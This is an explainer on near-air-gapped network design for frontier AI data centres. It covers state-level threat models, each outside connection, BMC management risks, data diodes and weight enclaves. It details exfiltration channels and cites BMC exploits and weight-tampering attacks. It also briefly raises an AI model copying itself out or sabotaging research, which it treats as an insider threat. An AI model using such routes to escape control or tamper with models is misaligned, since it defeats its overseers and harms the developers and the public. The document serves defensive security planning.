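# Near-air-gapped network design for AI data centres under long-term surveillance

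## What a near-air-gapped AI data centre is and whom it is built against

A near-air-gapped AI data centre holds the weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) behind a boundary with no general connection to outside networks. Data crosses the boundary only through a few narrow channels. Some run one way, some carry only a limited number of bits per second, and some rely on a person carrying a storage device in or out. Governments have long used similar methods to keep classified networks apart from the internet. Applying them to commercial AI is recent, and much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND.

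The designers assume their opponent is the intelligence service of a capable state, which is already watching and can wait years for a mistake. Many of the precautions would be excessive against ordinary criminals.

### Weights and the value of a copy

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. The program that applies them is short compared with the weights themselves.

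Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and the research behind the training method. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together, but might infer it from the structure of the weights.

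A developer also loses control over a stolen copy of its model. It can watch for misuse and close accounts only while the model runs on machines it controls, and it cannot revoke the stolen copy. Whoever holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale, and a rival state could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

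In 2024, RAND put the weight files of frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a line carrying one gigabit per second. RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. The architecture is far less information, and an engineer can memorise it and walk out of the building. Limiting how much data can leave therefore protects weights much better than it protects ideas.

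### Air-gapped and near-air-gapped

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the US body that sets rules for classified and military networks, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control" (CNSS, 2015). For example, someone copies files to a drive and plugs it into the other machine. CNSS took its wording from an older internet engineering document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists the definition, but NIST's *Glossary* only compiles definitions from other documents and asks readers to cite the originals.

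The wording does not mention radio. On a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body for website certificates, Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly", as quoted in Josefowitz's reply, *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022). The second condition arguably covers wireless links already, because they move data without a person transferring it by hand. Adding the words would still help inspectors, who would not have to argue the point.

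A facility that answers customers' questions fails the second condition however good its hardware is, because queries arrive and answers leave seconds later without a person carrying them. Data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction, do not change this, since they also move data automatically. NIST's glossary also defines a *logical perimeter*, which includes everyone who receives a system's output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority"; the point of review, it adds, is commonly called an air gap. By that standard, every customer of an online model is inside the perimeter. RAND's benchmark for the highest level of security allows for this problem by keeping weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use".

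*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls its research network air-gapped from external networks but also lets it span distant buildings joined by encrypted links. The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies and government. Its use of "air-gapped" is defensible because an air gap is a relation between two systems, so a network can be air-gapped from the internet while its own sites exchange data. But a line between two cities runs through places the operator does not guard, and anyone who reaches it can record the traffic.

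"Near-air-gapped" is a more accurate name for all such designs than "air-gapped". A near-air-gapped facility has no general outside connection, only a small number of crossings that are one-way, rate-limited or manual. The word "near" is a reminder to check each crossing, because an attacker will look there first.

### The opponent

RAND ranks security by the attacks a system could stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, one at SL2 most professionals who attack opportunistically, and one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state services, of a kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim such a system would thwart most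 of them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the SL5 attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The operation spends years on the task with up to $1 billion, and can draw on a state's infrastructure and on access the state has built up over decades. That budget is about thirteen times the reported cost of training GPT-4, so spending it to obtain an ordinary commercial model would make little sense. It makes sense for the draft's main use case, an AI company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for building the next models than for what customers would pay. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but leaves measures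 specific to that danger to later versions.

RAND collected some indications that an opponent of this size is realistic. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents reported by the Washington Post. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, though he was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that handles his agency's budget. The Task Force's 1,000 would be well under one per cent of that number. RAND also points out that a state can reuse the tools it develops, so its next attack costs less than the full price of the first. It is much less certain what such a service could do against a well-defended target. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

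### Patient surveillance as a design assumption

Patient surveillance is the assumption that a state service is already collecting a site's traffic, signals and knowledge of its staff and suppliers, and can wait years to use them. Designers make this assumption before they have evidence about their own site. It has official precedent in the CNSS definition of an "advanced persistent threat" as a skilled, well-resourced adversary that builds footholds in a target's systems to extract information or do damage, or to "place itself in a position to do so in the future".

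An intelligence service that taps a line can store encrypted traffic and decrypt it later, after an employee sells a key, after someone finds a flaw in the equipment, or once a quantum computer can break the public-key methods that machines commonly use to agree on a key. Model weights recovered after eight years may be worth little, but research methods, network plans and the names of key staff, which may travel over the same line, can stay valuable longer.

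The service also studies people and companies. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", which means getting one's own agent hired. It also includes attacks through suppliers of equipment and code, and through vendors that only hold information about the target. An observer can make progress by learning which contractor services the cooling system and which engineer is in debt. None of this requires a connection to the data centre.

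Finally, the service is assumed to gain access somewhere and leave it unused. A dormant implant, or a recruited employee who does only their normal work, gives monitoring software almost nothing to detect. A log with no suspicious activity is therefore weak evidence that the network is uncompromised, so designers who accept this assumption rely more on barriers that work when an intruder is already inside.

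The longer an attacker keeps watching, the more likely it is to find a mistake it can exploit. Suppose the defenders have a 1% chance of making such a mistake in any month, and that the months are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If the attacker needs two independent defences to fail in the same month, each with that 1% chance, the five-year figure falls to about 0.6%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The protection is weaker if the layers are not independent, for example if one bribed administrator can open several at once.

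### Evidence for the assumption

The hacking group Volt Typhoon is the clearest documented case of a state service waiting inside foreign networks, though it comes from outside AI. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and allied agencies published findings on the group, which they attribute to the Chinese state. Its victims included operators of communications, energy, transport and water systems, and it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt services in a future crisis and that its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. It relied heavily on valid accounts and tools already on the machines, which made its activity hard to tell from an administrator's.

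Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a state will hold access for years without using it. It is weaker evidence about AI data centres, because the aim was sabotage and the victims were internet-connected organisations, many with modest defences. RAND observes more generally, drawing on earlier research on software flaws, that most advanced persistent threats go on for years before anyone discovers them.

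Evidence about AI facilities themselves is thinner and comes mostly from unnamed sources. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, TIME) describes a 2025 report by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, published by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the report and visited a leading US technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. They concluded that neither the data centres nor the AI companies could keep weights from a state-level attacker. They learned of one attack on a top US company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property, and another in which attackers targeted a single component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would allow theft of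 weights, one of which went unaddressed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

The Harris brothers' account names neither the companies nor the attackers in the two incidents, "intellectual property" need not mean weights, and outsiders cannot check the account. Their warning about construction is stronger because it does not depend on secret incidents. Edouard Harris said that dozens of sites could become stranded assets that nobody can retrofit to the necessary security level. This is compatible with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, wrote that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against high-priority operations by the most capable states.

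An opponent may also be able to gain access by renting space in the same data centre. In colocation, several companies lease racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, in their Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. American and Chinese firms now compete for scarce space in the same Southeast Asian markets, and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term contractors swap servers constantly. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device near a rival's rack or replace a part with an altered one. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which anyone stole weights this way. A developer with its own building avoids the risk from other tenants but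 still has to let contractors in.

Recent assessments suggest that a state might not need its rarest methods. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported in December 2026 that security assessments had placed both companies below RAND's Level 3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If that is right, the most urgent work at those companies is well below SL5. There is still a case for starting on isolation early, because buildings and hardware take years to plan.

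### The public record on stolen weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest case, the first incident in the Harris brothers' report, involved intellectual property of an unspecified kind. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a Hebrew ynet article published on 6 December 2026 about the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, treated theft of their models as a possibility.

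RAND counts at least one model, and arguably two, that were among the best at the time and whose weights leaked irretrievably, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already shared its model with researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with early customers, so neither leak required anyone to break into a guarded data centre.

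Two events in 2026 resembled theft of weights but were different. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described outsiders who had reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Access lets a person use a model on its owner's machines, and the owner can cut it off, but the owner cannot disable a copy of the weights. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training one's own model on the answers of a stronger one. The firms had drawn billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The campaign shows how much rivals want these capabilities, and that isolating the weights does not prevent distillation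 as long as the model answers the public.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modest evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence service that had copied a model could run it privately and would have every reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovered the theft might also keep quiet. But this reasoning could explain away any lack of evidence, however long it lasted, so it cannot show that a theft has taken place. The case for building against a patient opponent rests on what state services have done to other targets and on how much a copy of a model would be worth to them.

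## The connections an AI data centre has, and what happens to each

An ordinary AI data centre has many outside connections besides the line that carries customers' questions. Software arrives over the internet, suppliers check licences and collect fault reports, servers set their clocks from public time servers, and the cooling plant may send readings to its manufacturer. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, describes a shift towards treating isolation as an objective instead of a fixed condition. An operator needs a full list of what connects to what to check whether it has met that objective.

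### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computers of an AI data centre into four zones, adapting a scheme from NIST's earlier guidance on scientific supercomputers. NIST published the analysis in July 2026 as a first public draft. It describes AI data centres in general, most of which nobody intends to isolate.

The computing zone trains and runs models. Its servers hold accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic. Very fast links connect the chips within a rack, and a second fast network connects the racks. During training the accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, so most of the zone's traffic stays inside it. The zone receives data from storage, jobs from the management zone and requests from the access zone. It sends out answers, logs and checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model that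 let a training run resume after a failure.

The storage zone holds the datasets, the finished models and the checkpoints. In an ordinary facility it also fetches data from outside storage systems and may share models with other parties. Some AI services look up company documents or live databases before answering each question, which adds steady, small outgoing requests.

Users and administrators enter through the access zone, where the facility checks who they are. An AI gateway in this zone receives requests to the model, sends each to a suitable server and returns the answer. It can also filter content and limit how much each customer uses. Separate machines, called data transfer nodes, move large files in and out at high speed. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the data rate at these gateways in both directions.

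Administrators use the management zone to configure the other three zones. Its servers also schedule jobs, store staff accounts, translate machine names into network addresses and collect logs for the security team. The zone receives commands, updates and information about new threats, and sends out alerts and fault reports. Few of these messages are large, but many can change every machine in the building.

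Far less traffic crosses a data centre's outer boundary than moves inside it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which studies how inspectors could verify what a data centre does, estimates that equipment to copy the traffic crossing the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price. Equipment to copy the internal traffic would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and inspectors would probably have to rely on random samples of it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that the networks between accelerators lack the inspection points those standards rely on. An operator who cannot watch everything inside therefore has a strong reason to control the much smaller flow at the boundary.

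### The inventory

The table lists the outside connections of an ordinary facility and what a near-air-gapped design does with each. It follows the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues where the draft sets a rule. The draft bans external network connections and wireless devices, and it requires a staging area for everything that comes in, encrypted drives for bulk transfers, and an escort for visiting engineers. It has no specific rule for several other rows, such as clocks and grid control, so the table lists what an operator would need in order to do without those connections.

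| Connection | Normal purpose | What a patient opponent gains | Treatment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer queries | Questions in, answers out | A way to give the model chosen input, and a channel for data hidden in answers | Removed at a research site; rate-limited at a site that serves customers | A gateway that passes only short requests and answers, or a separate site for public models |
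| Staff remote access | Work from home or another office | Entry through one stolen login or infected laptop | Removed | Wired terminals in guarded rooms, on site or at an equally secure office |
| Company network | Email, documents, staff accounts | A path from the least protected computers to the most protected; a list of who works on what | Removed | Separate accounts inside; a second computer for email |
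| Software repositories | Libraries, drivers, updates | A chance to plant code; knowledge of which versions the site runs | One-way inward, or manual | An internal store of approved packages, filled from the staging area |
| Training-data feeds | Web pages, licensed and live data | A chance to plant text that alters the model; knowledge of what the developer is working on | One-way inward, or manual | Bulk deliveries through the staging area |
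| Backups and checkpoint copies | Recovery after a failure | A complete model in a less guarded place | Manual | Copies inside the weight enclave; encrypted drives at a second guarded site |
| Links to other sites | Joint training, shared research | Recorded traffic to decrypt later; the timing and volume of work | Removed between weight enclaves; rate-limited for anything else that leaves one | Encrypted drives for bulk data; pairs of inline encryptors on the remaining lines |
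| Vendor telemetry, licences and remote support | Fault reports, proof of payment, repairs from afar | A hardware inventory; a supplier's login that works inside | Removed | A local licence server; fault reports that staff review and carry out; escorted engineers |
| Name, time and certificate services | Finding machines, setting clocks, proving identity | A map of internal machines; a slow outgoing channel; control over what counts as expired | Removed, though time may come in one way | Internal name servers, an atomic clock, a private certificate authority |
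| Outside security monitoring | A contractor or cloud service looks for intruders | Privileged software on every machine; knowledge of what the defenders can see | One-way outward, or removed | A security team on site; threat information through the staging area |
| Power, cooling and grid control | Running the building; reports to manufacturers and the grid | The ability to stop or damage the site; a record of when training runs start and end | One-way outward | Operators on site; a data diode for readings; a telephone for the grid's instructions |
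| Wireless devices | Phones, cameras, sensors | A link that needs no cable through the wall | Removed | Wired equipment without working radio parts |
| Removable media | Carrying files between machines | Code on the way in, a whole model on the way out | Manual, under tight rules | Site-issued encrypted drives, with two people and a log entry for each trip |

If a site does serve customers, the gateway is safer outside the weight enclave, with the hardware that enforces the outbound cap between the gateway and the model. Guo and Tomlinson note that the gateway sometimes runs in the computing zone, for example when AI agents inside the facility use it. In a near-air-gapped site, that would put a program that reads strangers' input next to the machines holding the weights.

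Backups protect a model from loss but create more copies to steal. Owl Cyber Defense's *Comments on the Upcoming NIST Special Publication 1800-25A* recommends keeping at least one copy offline, because malicious software can spread across a network and destroy every backup attached to it. The company sells data diodes and suggests using them to feed such copies, but keeping one offline is standard advice. For an AI developer, though, each checkpoint is also what the Foundation for American Innovation calls a portable copy of the model. A second site protects against fire and sabotage but gives a thief another target, so it needs the same guards as the first.

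A courier who carries a 20-terabyte drive for one hour moves data at an average of about 44 gigabits per second, faster than many companies' internet connections. Hand-carried drives are therefore the highest-capacity outgoing channel in the design. Like an outbound cap on a cable, the rules for drives limit how much data can leave. They cover who may issue drives, who must be present when someone writes to one, and what happens to it afterwards.

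Hardware sent out for repair should follow the same rules. A failed storage drive returned to its manufacturer under warranty may still hold data, so an operator who cannot erase it reliably has to destroy it and pay for a new one.

### The management network

Every server in a large data centre contains a second, much smaller computer, called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory and software, and usually its own network port. It draws standby power, so it works even when the server is off. An administrator in another room can use it to restart a frozen server, see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware, the low-level software stored on chips instead of the disk. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in new AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so few operators could manage without these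 controllers. The management network connects the controllers to the management zone.

The BMC works beneath the operating system and is already running when someone presses the server's power button. The main processor then runs the board's own firmware, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system, and security programs start only after that. Each stage relies on the one before it, so someone who controls the BMC can change the firmware or the start-up settings before any security program is running. The BMC is also one of the best hiding places for an opponent who wants to wait several years, because programs on the main processor cannot normally see what it runs or what passes through its port, and reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk but not the BMC's firmware.

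CISA (2023) found that organisations often overlook strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation for baseboard management controllers. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said attackers could use their firmware to control a critical server remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools.

The best public account of what such an attack achieves is NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The company's own attack team examined BMC firmware that many data centres use, without access to the source code. They found 18 flaws and built working attacks for nine of them, including one that worked without a login. After gaining control of the BMC, they took over the server's operating system without any of its users' passwords. They also confirmed that they could turn off Secure Boot, the check that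 a server loads only signed start-up software. The firmware's supplier, American Megatrends (AMI), patched the flaws with NVIDIA's help.

Attackers also exploit such flaws outside the laboratory. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's controller software that let remote attackers bypass the login. On 25 June 2025, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline for a fix. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium sells firmware protection and so has an interest in the subject, though CISA, not Eclypsium, decided to list the flaw. The listing is good evidence that someone attacks these controllers, but it does not identify the victims or indicate that any were AI companies.

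One compromised controller can lead to thousands because it shares a network with the others. Most run the same firmware, so the same flaw probably works again. An operator who has patched 99.9% of 10,000 servers still has ten that the attacker can try. Administrators may also have set one password for a whole batch. Worst of all, the management zone contains tools that install firmware or settings on every server at once, and an attacker who reaches one of those needs no further flaws. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management network a "blast radius multiplier" for this reason, and recommends treating it as a Tier-0 network, the label security engineers give to systems that control all the others.

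The management network can also bypass an outbound cap. The cap limits the cables that carry the model's answers, but the BMC has a separate port, so an intruder on a server could pass the weights to the BMC and send them out that way. Many of these ports run at one gigabit per second, fast enough to move a two-terabyte model in an afternoon, though the connection between the server and its BMC may be slower. A weight enclave therefore needs its own management network inside the cap, because a network shared with the rest of the site would let data leave the enclave without being limited.

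The remaining measures are mostly ordinary ones, applied without exceptions:

- The management network has its own switches and cables, with no route to the company network or the internet. Separating it only by settings on shared switches leaves it one mistake away from being connected.
- Each controller can exchange data with the management servers but not with other controllers, and each has its own password.
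- Administrators work from a few wired consoles in a guarded room, and a change that affects many servers needs two people.
- New firmware goes through the staging area and then to a few test machines before the rest of the cluster.

Many operators do not yet isolate their management zone this well. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reported hundreds of exposed servers running an NVIDIA monitoring tool with a flaw that let anyone crash it without logging in. Crashing a monitoring tool is much less serious than stealing model weights, but it leaves the operator with less information while the tool is down. A facility with no outside route to its management zone would not have exposed the tool.

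An attacker at this level can also change a model instead of copying it. In October 2026 Eclypsium reported that its researchers had altered the weights of running models by tampering with the machines that ran them. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attack takes less than a minute, that users do not notice it, and that two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes management processors as one of several possible entry points and the server that runs the model as the easiest. NVIDIA, a partner in the demonstration according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026), replied that strong memory-access protections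 block this route.

Isolation would stop an outsider from starting such an attack over the internet, but it would not stop one that began with altered firmware in a new server. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that deny the server access to their memory and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. A hijacked BMC could then still shut a server down but would not reach the weights. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, so for now the barriers around the management network have to provide more of it.

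### Services that usually come from outside

Servers depend on several small services that most networks get from the internet. They are easy to forget because they carry so little data.

A name server turns a machine's name into its network address. An ordinary one passes any name it does not hold to other servers on the internet. A computer that cannot open websites may still send a few dozen characters to an attacker by putting them in a made-up name under a domain the attacker owns and looking it up. Sending a whole model this way would take a long time and a conspicuous number of requests, but an encryption key fits into one request. At a near-air-gapped site, the name servers hold only internal addresses and return an error for everything else. The NIST information-flow control that Thiergart and colleagues build on explicitly covers name lookups and the messages that set network routes.

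Clocks matter because investigators compare logs from thousands of machines, and because logins and certificates expire. Kerberos, a widely used login system, by default refuses a computer whose clock is more than five minutes off. Whoever controls the time source can lock people out, scramble the order of events in the logs or make an expired certificate look valid. An atomic clock inside the boundary removes the need to rely on an outside time source. Commercial atomic clocks can be accurate to one part in 10¹¹, which means they drift by about 0.9 microseconds a day, or 0.3 milliseconds a year. A technician could correct that by hand once a year. Many data centres use satellite receivers instead, but these are radios, and an attacker can imitate the satellites' signals. An operator who wants a satellite receiver can put it outside the guarded area, send its time in over a one-way fibre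 and check that time against the atomic clock before accepting it.

Certificates are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular machine. Public certificate authorities generally record the certificates they issue in public logs, which helps website owners spot forgeries. A company that uses public certificates for its internal servers may therefore publish those servers' names, and an observer who collects them for a few years learns a lot about how the network has grown. If the company uses a private authority inside the boundary, the names stay there. Staff can keep the authority's master key on a computer that they turn on only to sign something, with a second person present.

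Licences are harder to deal with because the operator cannot replace them alone. Much commercial software contacts its supplier's server to confirm that the customer has paid. Each check can reveal how many copies are running and on what hardware, both to the supplier and to anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks*, a sales page from a network equipment maker, says that most AI security tools also depend on the cloud for policy updates, threat information and telemetry. F5 sells an alternative, but the problem is easy to confirm by disconnecting such a tool from the internet. Some suppliers offer a licence server that the customer runs, or a licence file that works without contact. The buyer needs to get one of these into the contract because the supplier has little reason to add it after the sale.

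Remote support ends as well. Under the SL5 draft, a supplier's engineer may enter the guarded area only with a continuous escort who holds the highest level of clearance, and staff must log everything the engineer does. Fault reports can still go to the supplier if someone reads them first and removes anything that identifies the work in progress. Repairs take longer, particularly when the supplier's only expert on a problem is on another continent.

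An outside security firm that watches hundreds of customers may recognise an attack it saw elsewhere last week, and moving monitoring inside the data centre loses that advantage. F5 also warns that defences become "progressively blind" as threat feeds go stale. Daily deliveries through the staging area would keep the feeds a day old instead of months old. Copying logs outward through a data diode keeps some of the benefit of outside analysts, and an intruder inside cannot delete the copies. But the logs describe the network in detail, including which events trigger an alarm, so a patient opponent who obtained them from a contractor with weaker security could learn how to avoid detection.

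### Power, cooling and building controls

The pumps, chillers, switchgear and generators have their own controllers and their own network. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the computers that process data. Guo and Tomlinson leave them out of the four zones because a separate NIST project will cover them. An attacker who controls the cooling can stop a training run or damage equipment, and one who can only read the power meters still learns when large runs begin and end.

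Data centre operators have long tried to keep this equipment apart. *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), published by Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the data-centre body Uptime Institute, says that genuine physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites. Staff and software cross the supposed gap through USB drives, programming interfaces and remote-access portals. Live monitoring makes separation harder still. A quarterly report can be carried on a drive, but readings every second need a connection that stays open, and an ordinary open connection can also carry commands.

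A data diode lets the readings out without leaving a way in, because its hardware has a transmitter on the inside and only a receiver on the outside. Typically, a collecting computer reads the current values from each pump and meter through a two-way exchange that stays within the building's network. It puts the values into a fixed format and sends them through the diode to a second computer, which stores them in a copy of the database. The grid operator, the equipment manufacturer and the company's own planners query only this copy. Someone who breaks into it can read old temperatures and show false ones to other users, but cannot send a command back through the diode to a chiller.

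The receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, so most ordinary network software does not work across a diode. The sending software numbers each message so that the receiver can notice gaps, and it sends important ones more than once. If the outside copy stops updating, someone on site has to find out why.

Outgoing data still needs a rate limit. Suppose 10,000 sensors each produce a 16-byte reading every second. The diode then carries 160 kilobytes per second, and an intruder who got a two-terabyte model onto the building's network could send it out in about 145 days. With one reading per minute, the same transfer would take almost 24 years. The hardware has to enforce the lower rate, because an intruder would ignore the sensors' schedule. Per-minute readings also hide more of what the accelerators are doing, if each reading is an average over the minute.

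Instructions from outside need a different route. If the electricity grid operator needs the site to use less power, they can telephone the control room, and a person there can decide what to turn down. Adding a second diode for incoming commands would defeat the purpose of the first, because two diodes that point in opposite directions between the same computers make a two-way connection, even when each one works correctly.

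Newer cooling systems make this separation harder to maintain. Uptime Intelligence describes a pilot in March 2026 in which the software company Phaidra, working with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital, used AI to direct cooling to accelerators before they heated up. Thermal spikes fell by 75% to 80%. The system responds in under ten seconds, while the ordinary controller takes three to five minutes. It probably needs a continuous two-way connection between the racks' power supply and the cooling controller, and it also sends data to the cloud. A near-air-gapped site could drop the cloud connection by running the software on its own machines, if the supplier allows it. The racks and the cooling plant would still share a link, so an attacker who compromised a pump controller would be closer to reaching the accelerators. The ordinary controller takes over if the AI system fails, so a site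 can also do without the AI and accept hotter chips or slower work.

Cameras and sensors add connections the operator may not have planned. Uptime Intelligence notes that many of these devices use wireless or mobile networks and come with default passwords, and that security cameras are often mounted outside the building but connected to the network inside. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the guarded area and rely on wired intrusion sensors there. Removing a device's radio is safer than turning it off in a menu, because anyone who controls the device can turn the radio back on. According to *NSA proposes common-sense fixes to OT security standards*, by runZero, which sells tools for finding devices on networks, the NSA wants industrial controllers to include a way to physically disable Wi-Fi. Until such controllers are common, an operator may have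 to remove the radio from new equipment before installing it.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far guarded areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Separate systems for each area would cost more and take up more of the building, but shared systems would give maintenance staff, including anyone an adversary has recruited, a reason to enter every area.

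## The case for an isolated research network with separate weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force proposes cutting a frontier AI developer's research network off from outside networks and putting the weights of the developer's best models behind a second boundary inside that network. Researchers would use the models every day, but only a small set of checked programs would handle the weights.

The group began as a project within a US think tank. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its mission is to give American AI laboratories the option of reaching SL5. Lisa Thiergart, one of its two leaders, has since founded a separate organisation to continue the work. In the draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director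 of the NSA, but add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Version 0.1 still appears to be the latest. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the next version among the group's planned projects.

The draft is an overlay, a list of changes to the NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a measure may be missing because a company could add it later.

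### A laboratory that uses its own best model

A developer that isolated its best model would lose the income from selling access to it. That loss matters less in the draft's main use case, a laboratory close to automating AI research. There the model plans experiments, writes the code and interprets the results, and each improvement goes into the next model. As signs that this stage is near, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.

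Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts. But a data centre planned today would still be in use well after those dates, so the design could be worth having even if the forecasts are several years too early.

Sales matter less in this scenario, so the research network doesn't need a public part, and the draft doesn't allow one. Customers could still use weaker models that run elsewhere. In a talk ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. The draft allows a company to run them for staff.

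Staff must still be able to work on an isolated network. Thiergart said that the strict compartments common in American government programmes would reduce an AI company's productivity too much, and that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to live beside a data centre. The two-layer design is meant to address both problems. Researchers share one large network that can reach an office in San Francisco, and the strictest rules apply only to the machines that hold the weights.

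She also gave a reason for isolation that would still apply if a foreign rival already had equally good models. Suppose two countries' developers are level when AI research begins to accelerate itself. A successful act of sabotage might then delay one of them by a few weeks that it could never make up, and sabotage that only made training slightly worse might go unnoticed. Thiergart admitted that nobody knows how long a laboratory would take to recover. The draft is nevertheless meant to protect models from alteration and disruption as well as theft, and it extends the same protection to research code, the data that goes into models and the answers they produce.

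### Inside the weight enclave

A weight enclave holds the "covered models", which a company has decided need SL5 protection, and every machine that works directly on their weights. Training and fine-tuning happen there because they change the weights. Inference (running a finished model to get answers) and mechanistic interpretability (examining the numbers inside a model to find out how it arrives at an answer) happen there because they read the weights.

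Interpretability research also produces too much data to move elsewhere. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 10,000 two-byte numbers, generates about two megabytes of internal values per token. A study of one million tokens would yield two terabytes, as much as the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes each. A connection that could carry this data out of the enclave could also carry out the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues put the programs that need the data inside the enclave and let only summaries out.

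Each enclave sits in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Anything too large for the outbound cap travels on encrypted drives.

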